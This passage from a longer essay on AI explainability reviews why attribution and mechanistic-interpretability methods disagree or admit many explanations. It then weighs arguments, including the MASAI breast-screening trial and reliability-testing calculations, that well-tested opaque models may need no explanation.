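The size of the features also greatly affected how well the methods agreed. On photographs, the rank correlation between SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input) was 0.90 when they scored whole regions. The correlation between two other methods that scored individual pixels was 0.001.

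Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods may disagree more on complex models because each method then gets the explanation wrong in its own way. This may be part of the reason, but the methods in the AND example disagree without any of them being wrong. The pattern in the defendants data also fits the idea that methods answer different questions. The plain gradient, which is the slope of the output as one input changes, agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages that slope over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope between a baseline and the input and multiplies it by the difference between the two. But methods that measure only a slope disagreed with methods that also multiply it by the input. An applicant's income, for example, could have a small slope but a large product because the income is large.

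The researchers then showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement. This suggests that they have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. We can't infer how often people face this choice, because the sample is small and the researchers chose the pairs to show various levels of agreement.

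### Does the explanation depend on the model?

A faithful explanation should at least change if the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Saliency maps are attributions drawn as pictures, with the important pixels highlighted. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its learned weights with random ones in 17 steps, working back from the output to the input. After each step they compared the new map with the original. They ran similar tests on smaller networks that classified images of clothes and handwritten digits.

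The maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, a method that highlights broad regions, changed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, gave nearly the same map however much of the network was destroyed. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, but the signs of the scores lost any relation to the original almost immediately, which could not be seen from the picture alone.

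In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, and its test accuracy is no better than guessing. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. They compared these maps to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model, and found the two strikingly similar. Because objects have edges, a map of edges looks like a plausible explanation regardless of what the network does.

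Later work cast doubt on using the test to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random noise does extremely well on it, because a noisy map has no correlation with any other map and so appears to respond strongly to every change. They also pointed out that randomising only the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If those earlier layers ignore the grass in a photograph, the whole network ignores it both before and after the change, and a faithful map should show this both times. This objection seems weaker when every layer is random, which is when the result for Guided Backpropagation is most worrying. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the test.

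Binder and colleagues compared the sanity checks with an occlusion test, which replaces regions of the image with blurred patches and measures whether the network's confidence falls fastest when the highest-scoring regions are replaced. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods on this test, although it had done worse than them on the sanity checks. However, the network might lose confidence in the occlusion test because a photograph with blurred patches is unlike its training data. The test also measures the effect of removing regions, so it should favour methods that estimate this effect.

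The sanity check is still useful for ruling out methods, because a map that doesn't depend on the model's weights can't help anyone debug them. But passing the check is weak evidence that an explanation is right, because noise also passes.

### An impossibility theorem

A rejected applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large class of attribution methods can't reliably answer such questions. The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties,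 and people often consider them more reliable for that reason.

The problem is visible in a model whose only input is income, with zero income as the baseline. Completeness then fixes income's attribution at f(x) − f(0). Suppose one model's approval score rises steadily from 0.2 at zero income to 0.6 at £40,000, and keeps rising. Another model's score climbs from 0.2 at zero income to 0.8 at £30,000, falls back to 0.6 at £40,000, and keeps falling. For an applicant who earns £40,000, income's attribution is +0.4 in both models, even though a raise would increase the approval score in the first and lower it in the second.

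The general proof uses the same trick. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both, by bending the function somewhere else. They state the result in terms of a test that looks only at the attribution and decides between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity is the test's guaranteed chance of reporting "falling" when that is true, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of not reporting it when the model is rising. The theorem is that

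specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so no such test has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the question is about, which is usually true. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with simple bends elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough, but linear models aren't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

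Despite the theorem, the plain gradient correctly detects whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently tiny change. The guarantee covers every model in the class, including odd ones that training might never produce, so someone who knows more about the model could do better. The scores may still divide up a total correctly, which is what they are meant to do.

To test whether trained networks are any easier, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They took 20 test cases per dataset and found the true answer by varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image features were single pixels, which few people ask about, so the tabular results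 probably matter more.

Their alternative is to change the input and rerun the model many times. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether a 5% change in one feature ever moves the output by more than 1%. Their formula implies that five random trials would detect this with a probability of about 92%, and would never raise a false alarm. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features together. That is still practical for most models, but someone has to choose the ten features.

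Scoring groups of inputs may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even on simple functions with one group of correlated features, but gives a positive result for attributions to whole groups. In the AND example, a method could give the job and the clean record a joint score of 1 without having to split it between them.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability make more ambitious claims, since they propose an algorithm and say where in the network it runs. They can test such a claim by intervening on the network's internal parts, asking the same removal and addition questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a part as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active.

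Suppose a small network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Someone proposes that it computes (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), and that a particular unit holds the value of A OR B. To test this:

1. Run the network on (1, 0). The output is 1.
2. Run it on (0, 0) and record the unit's activation, which should represent "A OR B is false".
3. Run it on (1, 0) again, but replace the unit's activation with the recorded one.

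If the proposal is right, the output should now be 0, because the rest of the algorithm receives "false" as the value of A OR B. The researcher repeats this for other pairs of inputs and counts how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. This test is much stricter than checking outputs alone.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass. They trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each, so that it was small enough to search exhaustively. Using the swapping test, they tried two different algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network with a perfect score, including placements for both algorithms. They also found 85 perfect circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when the rest is removed. Each circuit could be consistently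 read as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings. Most of these explanations were incompatible with each other.

The problem got worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. No network in the size experiment had exactly one circuit reading. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the readings to one either.

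These are toy networks, and XOR has only four input combinations, so a false explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues accept that their result may not apply to large models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also consider the view that the problem doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the model. That seems fine for some purposes, but less so for a developer who wants to know what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs, where two explanations that agreed on every test may disagree.

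### Replies from later work

Some explanations that seem to compete may just be parts of one mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two internal units A and B both copy the input X, and the output is A OR B. A alone reproduces the model's behaviour, and so does B alone, so there are two equally small circuits and no reason to prefer either. But if we set B to 1 while X is 0, the full model outputs 1 and the circuit with only A outputs 0. Only the explanation with both units passes tests that include single-unit interventions like this. So at least some of the non-uniqueness comes from weak tests, and better tests can remove it.

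Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extended the question to language models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token (a word or piece of a word) from earlier in a sequence, but the tokens were common in some runs and rare in others. The circuits had different connections, but this was weak evidence of separate mechanisms for common and rare tokens, because connections found with one kind of token also worked with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that used two mechanisms.

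This is partly reassuring about where a mechanism is, since two different diagrams may describe the same computation. But it doesn't settle what the computation is, and Méloux and colleagues had found many incompatible interpretations of a single circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also proves that circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour, and treats this as a normal consequence of how large networks store information. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that comparing explanations at a chosen level of detail requires accepting some non-uniqueness.

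In a demonstration by the company Goodfire, a language model answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, then "Simba" when researchers removed 18 neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tried similar questions on three smaller models, selecting 12 neurons for each question and testing all 4,096 subsets of them. Replacing the activations of all 12 with ones from a simpler question, whose answer was the intermediate step (Simba, in the riddle), changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of random neurons never changed it. But often a few of the 12 were enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, and in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the cut-off between these two groups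 after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs another test.

Yavuz also found 12 neurons in a model that passed the usual checks even though they carried no visible information about the answer. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. An intervention can therefore show that a model depends on a part without showing what that part does.

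### Explanations that guarantee the output

Another approach uses logic. A *sufficient reason* is a set of inputs that, when fixed at their current values, guarantees the model's answer whatever the other inputs are. A *contrastive reason* is a set of inputs that we can alter to change the answer. For the successful applicant, the only sufficient reason in the AND example is the job and the clean record together, while in the OR example either is sufficient by itself. This approach therefore distinguishes the two banks that got identical Shapley values, although it may give more than one explanation for the same decision.

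A correctly computed explanation of this kind can't be unfaithful, because its guarantee is a fact about the model, but it is hard to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "smallest". An explanation is subset-minimal if we can't drop any input from it, and cardinally minimal if no other explanation has fewer inputs. A loan form with sixty yes-or-no entries has 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible sets of entries. Checking a single set of ten by brute force means trying 2⁵⁰ combinations of the other fifty.

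Better algorithms can avoid much of this work in particular cases, but probably not in general. Bassan and colleagues note that finding the sufficient reason with the fewest inputs is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so no known method runs in a manageable time on every large tree. For neural networks, the problem is in a class that researchers believe to be harder still. Finding the smallest contrastive reason is easy for a decision tree but NP-hard for a neural network.

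The guarantee can also be too strict. A sufficient reason for "car" has to hold for every possible setting of the remaining pixels, including patterns no camera would produce, so it might include most of the photograph. Researchers therefore often require only that the answer stay the same with a probability of, say, 95%. This makes some problems harder. Fixing one more input can lower the probability, so we can't just drop inputs one by one until the guarantee fails. For decision trees, finding even a subset-minimal explanation becomes NP-hard.

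Bassan and colleagues proved that the difficulty largely goes away for global explanations, which describe the model's average behaviour over a whole dataset. Fixing more inputs never makes a global explanation worse, and an algorithm can find a subset-minimal set in polynomial time, even for a neural network. An auditor could use such an explanation to learn which entries on the form mostly determine the bank's decisions, but it wouldn't show why the bank rejected a particular applicant.

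### Explanations as statistics

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024, presented at ICML 2025), Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg argue that the field should stop asking whether something is "an explanation". Attributions, accuracy and measures of fairness all reduce a complicated function to a few numbers, just as a statistic such as the mean does with a complicated dataset. Any such number is useful only if it has an *interpretation*, meaning that it captures some intuitive question and people know how the number relates to that question.

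Accuracy does well by this standard, because a low error rate means the model will probably label a new case correctly if the case comes from the same source. Counterfactual explanations also have an interpretation, since they show what would have to change to get a different result. Bordt and colleagues think most feature attributions lack one. These methods are all supposed to measure which features are important, but their scores differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing.

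The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a total that satisfies a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. This could be used to defend it as an explanation, and Bordt and colleagues accept arguments of this form in principle. But the conditions are about dividing a total fairly, and people who look at an attribution usually want to know something else, such as what would happen if an input changed. For the AND and OR banks, the answer to that question can differ even though the Shapley values are the same.

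Bordt and colleagues expect people to misuse even numbers that have an interpretation. Scientists have often mistaken the p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true, and attributions are at least as complicated. For instance, people have wrongly concluded that a model is fair because its attribution gives a protected characteristic a score of zero. They recommend using a fairness measure to check whether a model is fair, though an explanation might then help someone find out why it is unfair.

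They don't expect benchmarks to settle what an attribution means either. The mean and the median describe different things, so it wouldn't make sense to choose between them by their scores on a collection of datasets. The faithfulness tests in this section have a similar limit. An occlusion test can show that one method predicts the effect of blurring better than another, which matters if blurring resembles the change a developer is worried about.

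## Why do some argue that a well-tested model needs no explanation?

Since explanations are so hard to check, it may be better to test the model and leave it unexplained. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Like LeCun, he pointed to aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Doctors have also used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London thought evidence that a drug helps is a better reason to prescribe it than a theory of how it helps.

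Medical theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because participants who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. Both treatments had plausible explanations for why they should work, and only testing revealed that those explanations were wrong.

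If this is right, preferring explainable tools can hurt people. Suppose an explainable model finds 90 of every 100 tumours and a black box finds 95. A hospital that insists on the explainable model will miss five more tumours per hundred. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless it brings benefits that offset the risk. He limited the claim to fields where people know little about the underlying causes. Structural engineers, by contrast, know why a bridge stands up, so it is reasonable to expect explanations from them.

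London also responded to the example of Caruana's pneumonia model, which rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and with that care they died less often. So the model correctly predicted who was likely to die under standard practice, and was wrong only when used to decide who needed treatment. London recommends validating a system for one specific decision and using it only for that decision. This seems fair, but it works only if somebody notices that predicting deaths under standard practice is different from deciding who needs treatment.

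### The argument in steps

The general argument goes roughly like this:

1. We should judge a tool by its results for the people it affects.
2. Testing can establish how good those results are, even if nobody knows how the tool works.
3. People can get the other things they want from explanations, such as assurance of fairness, in other ways.
4. Insisting on an explainable tool sometimes means accepting worse results.
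5. So if a tool has done well enough in testing, the lack of an explanation is not a reason to reject it or to replace it with a less accurate one.

Explanations can be useful even if the conclusion is true, and the conclusion is no reason to reject one that doesn't reduce accuracy. If a readable model performs as well as the black box on some task, premise 4 is false for that task and the argument gives no reason to prefer the black box.

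Buijsman compares premise 1 to what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. On this view, a criminal trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, even though it sometimes convicts an innocent person. An individual verdict is justified because the court followed a just procedure. Similarly, a doctor could justify a diagnosis by saying that it came from a system that is right often enough, without knowing how the system reached it.

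### Reliability as more than a test score

Durán and Jongsma's computational reliabilism (2021) supports the second premise. It holds that a reliable process is enough to justify believing a system's results. They argue that doctors using a system that recommends chemotherapy doses are justified in trusting that a dose is right because the system is reliable. Buijsman quotes them as saying that their approach to opacity "makes no attempts to solve it".

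Much therefore depends on what makes a system reliable. In 2024, Durán defined a reliable algorithm as one that people have specified, coded, used and maintained with the help of *reliability indicators*. These come from sources such as formal methods, performance metrics, experts' competence and the research culture around the system.

This is the reason to reject the system that scores criminality from faces, even if it classifies 95% of held-out photographs correctly. If the experts are right about faces, the 95% probably has another cause. Perhaps the police took the photographs of convicted people, the other photographs came from company websites, and the system is detecting the difference in lighting. Testing it on another thousand photographs collected in the same way wouldn't help, because the result would be the same 95%.

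The right course is less clear when the indicators conflict and the experts might be wrong. Suppose specialists doubt that a certain disease is visible in an eye scan, but a network detects it accurately at five hospitals with different equipment. Under computational reliabilism, we should give the specialists' doubts some weight. But most of London's examples are of experts whose theories turned out to be a worse guide than the trials, so he would presumably want us to trust the results from the five hospitals. The two positions lead to the same conclusion about explanations but could lead to different conclusions about whether a particular system is ready to use.

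Buijsman also points out that reliabilism can be read as a theory of justified *belief*, while the practical question is whether people are justified in *using* a system. A doctor might be justified in believing a dose is right, because 98% of the system's doses are right. But if the other 2% would kill the patient, it doesn't follow that she should give the dose without a second check.

### Krishnan's three problems

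The third premise is that people can meet the other goals of explanation in other ways. Krishnan's 2020 paper defends it by considering three problems that people expect explanations to solve.

The first is justification. Someone who has to defend a decision seems to need to know the reasons for it. Krishnan, like Durán and Jongsma, answers that a sufficiently reliable process provides justification by itself.

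The second is discrimination, which Krishnan thinks people can detect from the distribution of outcomes alone. Suppose a bank approves 90% of the applicants in one group who would have repaid a loan, but only 75% of those in another. The bank can see this gap without knowing the network's weights. Researchers have also developed many techniques for reducing such gaps without an explanation, such as setting a different approval threshold.

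The third problem is how to reconcile conflicting judgements from a human and a machine. Krishnan thinks this doesn't require an explanation either. One alternative is to compare their track records. Say a radiologist and a model each give a yes-or-no answer on 1,000 scans. The radiologist is right on 900 and the model on 940, and they disagree on 100. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the model is right in 70 and the radiologist in 30. If that is all we know, we should follow the model whenever they disagree.

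This policy gets 940 scans right. Someone who could pick out the 30 scans where the radiologist was right would get 970, so more information about each case could help. An explanation might provide that information, but so might a record of which kinds of scan the model usually gets wrong. Which of these helps people is an empirical question that depends on how they respond to the advice.

### Running a model or looking inside it

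Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes the more ambitious claim that being able to run a model is necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while interpretability is neither. Shen defines trust in terms of a *contract*, which specifies the kind of data the model will be used on, what to measure, and what counts as success. For example, a contract might require the model to miss fewer than 5% of pneumonia cases in every age group on chest X-rays from hospital B. Trusting the model means believing, given the evidence about its behaviour, that it will probably fulfil the contract. Shen calls a piece of such evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a *behaviour certificate*.

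Shen then describes four levels of access to a model:

- At level 0, people don't know that the model exists.
- At level 1, they know about it and may have seen some inputs and outputs, but can't run it freely.
- At level 2, they can run it on anything they like but can't see how it works.
- At level 3, they can also understand what it has learned and how it makes decisions.

The argument that level 2 is sufficient is that a contract concerns only what the model does, and someone at level 2 can measure anything the model does without needing level 3. To argue that level 2 is also necessary, Shen considers someone who understands a model's workings but can't run it. That understanding might be enough for a very simple program, but programmers test complicated ones even after reading the code. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned about a program, "I have only proved it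 correct, not tried it".

Sufficiency follows almost directly from Shen's definitions, so it is hard to dispute, but it is less useful than it sounds because nobody can run a model on every X-ray that hospital B will ever take. Shen accepts that establishing trust at level 2 can take enormous effort in practice, and that there is often no data from the contract's setting before the model goes into use. People then have to infer how the model will behave from other data, and they can infer wrongly. Developers of early medical models saw them do well on data from one hospital and concluded that they would do well at another, although the evidence supported only a conclusion about the first.

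Shen also counts some findings from interpretability as behaviour certificates. In one example, an analysis finds that an image classifier uses spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so it will probably fail on sauce without a spoon. As with the cars and highways, someone at level 2 could discover this by testing, if they thought of it. So even if interpretability is never strictly necessary, it might sometimes be much quicker than testing, and Shen agrees that it can save data.

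Some goals, such as ethical behaviour, are hard to write into a contract. Doshi-Velez and Kim saw such gaps as the main reason to want explanations. Shen would rather people put more effort into defining what they want in measurable terms. That is good advice, but it doesn't help when people overlook a goal.

### An opaque system in a randomised trial

The best evidence for the second premise may be the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast cancer screening. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and many countries have a shortage of radiologists. The trial tested whether a deep learning system called Transpara could safely replace some of the radiologists' work.

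In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used software to randomly assign each woman's scan to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the AI system Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans received each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scans that scored 8 or more, could turn on marks showing suspicious areas after first reading the scan without them. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for more tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

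The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women had enrolled, which required a detection rate above 3 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the standard group, so the trial continued.

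Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported detection and workload for all the women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*. These are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

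| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

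Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. One worry about finding more cancers is that some would never have caused harm. Of the extra cancers, 23 had not spread into the surrounding tissue, but 12 of those were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade.

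The result for interval cancers is more modest. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the trial's target of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The researchers did not need to know how Transpara computes its scores to get these results. Random assignment made the two groups alike except for chance differences, so the researchers could attribute the difference in detection to the new procedure. London recommends this kind of testing.

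But the MASAI trial tested a model working with radiologists, at least one of whom read every scan, so it is weaker evidence for letting an opaque model decide by itself. Some evidence for that comes from a trial Sánchez describes with 900 people, in which a deep learning system screened for diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its answers and met the targets set in advance. The marks in MASAI also showed radiologists where to look. They did not show why an area was suspicious, but they would count as explanations under some of the looser definitions of explainability. Since no group in MASAI received fuller explanations, we can't tell whether those would have improved the results further.

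A high test score is much weaker evidence that a model helps in practice than a randomised trial, which can reveal problems the test missed. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a neural network that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had, and did so faster. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those who didn't. Hildt suggests that they may have ignored the alerts partly because the alerts came without reasons, but nobody has studied this, and the many false alarms could also be responsible.

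### What two citizens' juries preferred

The first premise, that results are what matter, is partly a question of values. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues put it to two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019 (*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 2021). Each jury's 18 members were chosen to resemble the English population and spent five days hearing from experts and discussing the question.

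The jurors chose between three imaginary systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions. System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, showing which factors mattered but not how. System C used deep learning, was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Scenario | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: most accurate, no explanation |
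|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors mostly thought about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One remark compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order the balls came up in. For job applications, jurors thought feedback would help people do better next time and doubted that there was always a single best candidate for a system to find. In the criminal justice scenario, they worried about biased data and wanted a decision that officers could discuss with the offender.

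Doctors may feel differently. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the survey did not ask them to give up any accuracy for it. The jurors did have to choose between accuracy and explanation, but the researchers made up the accuracy levels to force that choice. The witnesses also differed between scenarios. In the medical scenarios they included a patient waiting for a kidney, while in the other two they were people who would use the system, such as recruiters, but not people who would be judged with it. This might account for some of the difference in the votes, but probably not all of it.

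Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, accept London's comparison with aspirin and lithium for health outcomes but reject the first premise. Patients want to make their own choices, and an opaque system may hide value judgements they would disagree with. When a decision distributes scarce resources, respect for the people affected requires giving them reasons they could at least recognise as relevant.

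Matching donor kidneys is a decision of this kind, and 33 of the 36 jurors chose the system that gives no reasons. This is some evidence that people don't feel wronged by such a system before it makes a decision about them. But the lottery comparison covers only the winner. A patient who has waited three years without a match may well want to know why, and the jurors' vote can't settle what that patient is owed.

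### Are models like drugs?

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to the drug analogy. They agree that explanations can't replace trials, but say that a hospital doesn't have to choose between the two, because it can test a model thoroughly and also ask for an explanation. London could accept this wherever the explanation doesn't make the model less accurate.

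They also point out that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because hospitals want to control the ways these machines can fail, and this takes some knowledge of how they work. AI might be more like these machines, but it could just as well be like electrocardiogram machines, which Shen notes doctors trust without knowing how they work, so the comparison does little to settle whether AI needs explanation.

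A better objection is that evidence from a drug trial carries over to later patients in ways that evidence from a model's trial may not. Doctors often know what side effects to expect from a drug because they have seen them with similar drugs. It is harder to predict how a network might fail. Few people would have predicted, for example, that Tesla's software might mistake the full moon for a traffic light.

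Doctors can ask whether a new patient resembles the patients in a drug trial. For a model, they also need to ask whether the hospital's equipment and the way it records data resemble those in the trial. All the scans in MASAI came from one manufacturer's machines, and 16 radiologists at a single centre read them. A hospital with other machines can't assume it would get the same results. Sánchez cites a sepsis model, already in use, that did poorly when researchers tested it on outside data. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

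Developers can also update a model after its trial, whereas a drug's formula stays the same. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on past scans. The new version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the old one, while the share of interval cancers with that score hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%). MASAI did not test how this apparent improvement would affect screening. Under the trial's rules, the score decides whether one or two radiologists read a scan, so the new version would send different women's scans to a second reader.

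Surveillance after approval may also be harder for a model than for a drug. A patient and doctor can see a rash caused by a drug within days, but a tumour missed by a model may go unnoticed for two years, and even then it may be unclear whether another reader would have found it. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its main outcome in January 2026, and few developers will leave a model unchanged for that long.

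London could answer most of this by asking for more testing. He already wanted developers to test systems on several datasets that reflect the variety of real settings, and hospitals to keep auditing them as conditions change. A regulator could also approve each version of a model separately and require each hospital to check it on local scans. The differences between models and drugs are therefore mainly a reason to test models more often than drugs, and it would take a further argument to show that models also need explanations.

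That further argument could start from the fact that nobody can run a five-year trial with 100,000 women for every update and every hospital, so people need some way to judge whether an old result still applies. If researchers knew that a network relied on the shape of the tissue and not on some quirk of one manufacturer's machines, they would have more reason to expect it to work on another manufacturer's. Cinà and colleagues similarly suggest that, because trials are expensive and often fail, developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial. Both uses depend on the explanation being correct, and cheaper tests are an alternative to both. For instance, the researchers who compared the two versions of Transpara needed only old scans and a record of which women turned out to have cancer.

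## Can testing alone show that a model is reliable?

London responded to most worries about opaque models by proposing more testing. The amount needed depends mainly on how rare failures must be. A few thousand cases may be enough for a model that reads scans, but a system that must almost never fail could need more testing than anyone can do in a lifetime.

### What a perfect test record proves

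Suppose a model reads n scans without a single failure. Let p be its true failure rate, meaning the chance that it fails on a new scan from the same source. If the scans are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make such a record unlikely, so we can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

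p ≈ 3/n.

If a model never fails on n test cases, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 scans, the limit is about 1 in 1,000, because a model that fails that often has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of getting through all of them without a failure.

The model may be much better than this limit, but the test can't show it. A model that fails on average once in 3,000 scans would still pass the test without a failure 37% of the time. If a screening programme reads 100,000 scans a year, the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 100 failures a year.

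A single failure during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 4,700 scans in total, instead of 3,000, to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The scans also have to be independent. If 3,000 scans come from 300 patients with ten scans each, and the model tends to fail on all of a patient's scans or none, the test provides evidence closer to that from 300 independent scans, and the limit is closer to 1 in 100.

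For many tasks, limits like these are good enough. Standard double reading in the MASAI trial found 73.8% of cancers, so a model can improve on current practice without being shown to miss only one cancer in a million.

### One failure in a billion hours

The problem is much harder for systems whose failure could kill many people at once. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the most frequently quoted requirement was that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even if a critical system just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

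Under the 3/n rule, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running day and night.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, published a similar calculation the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their requirement was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy of such a system, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

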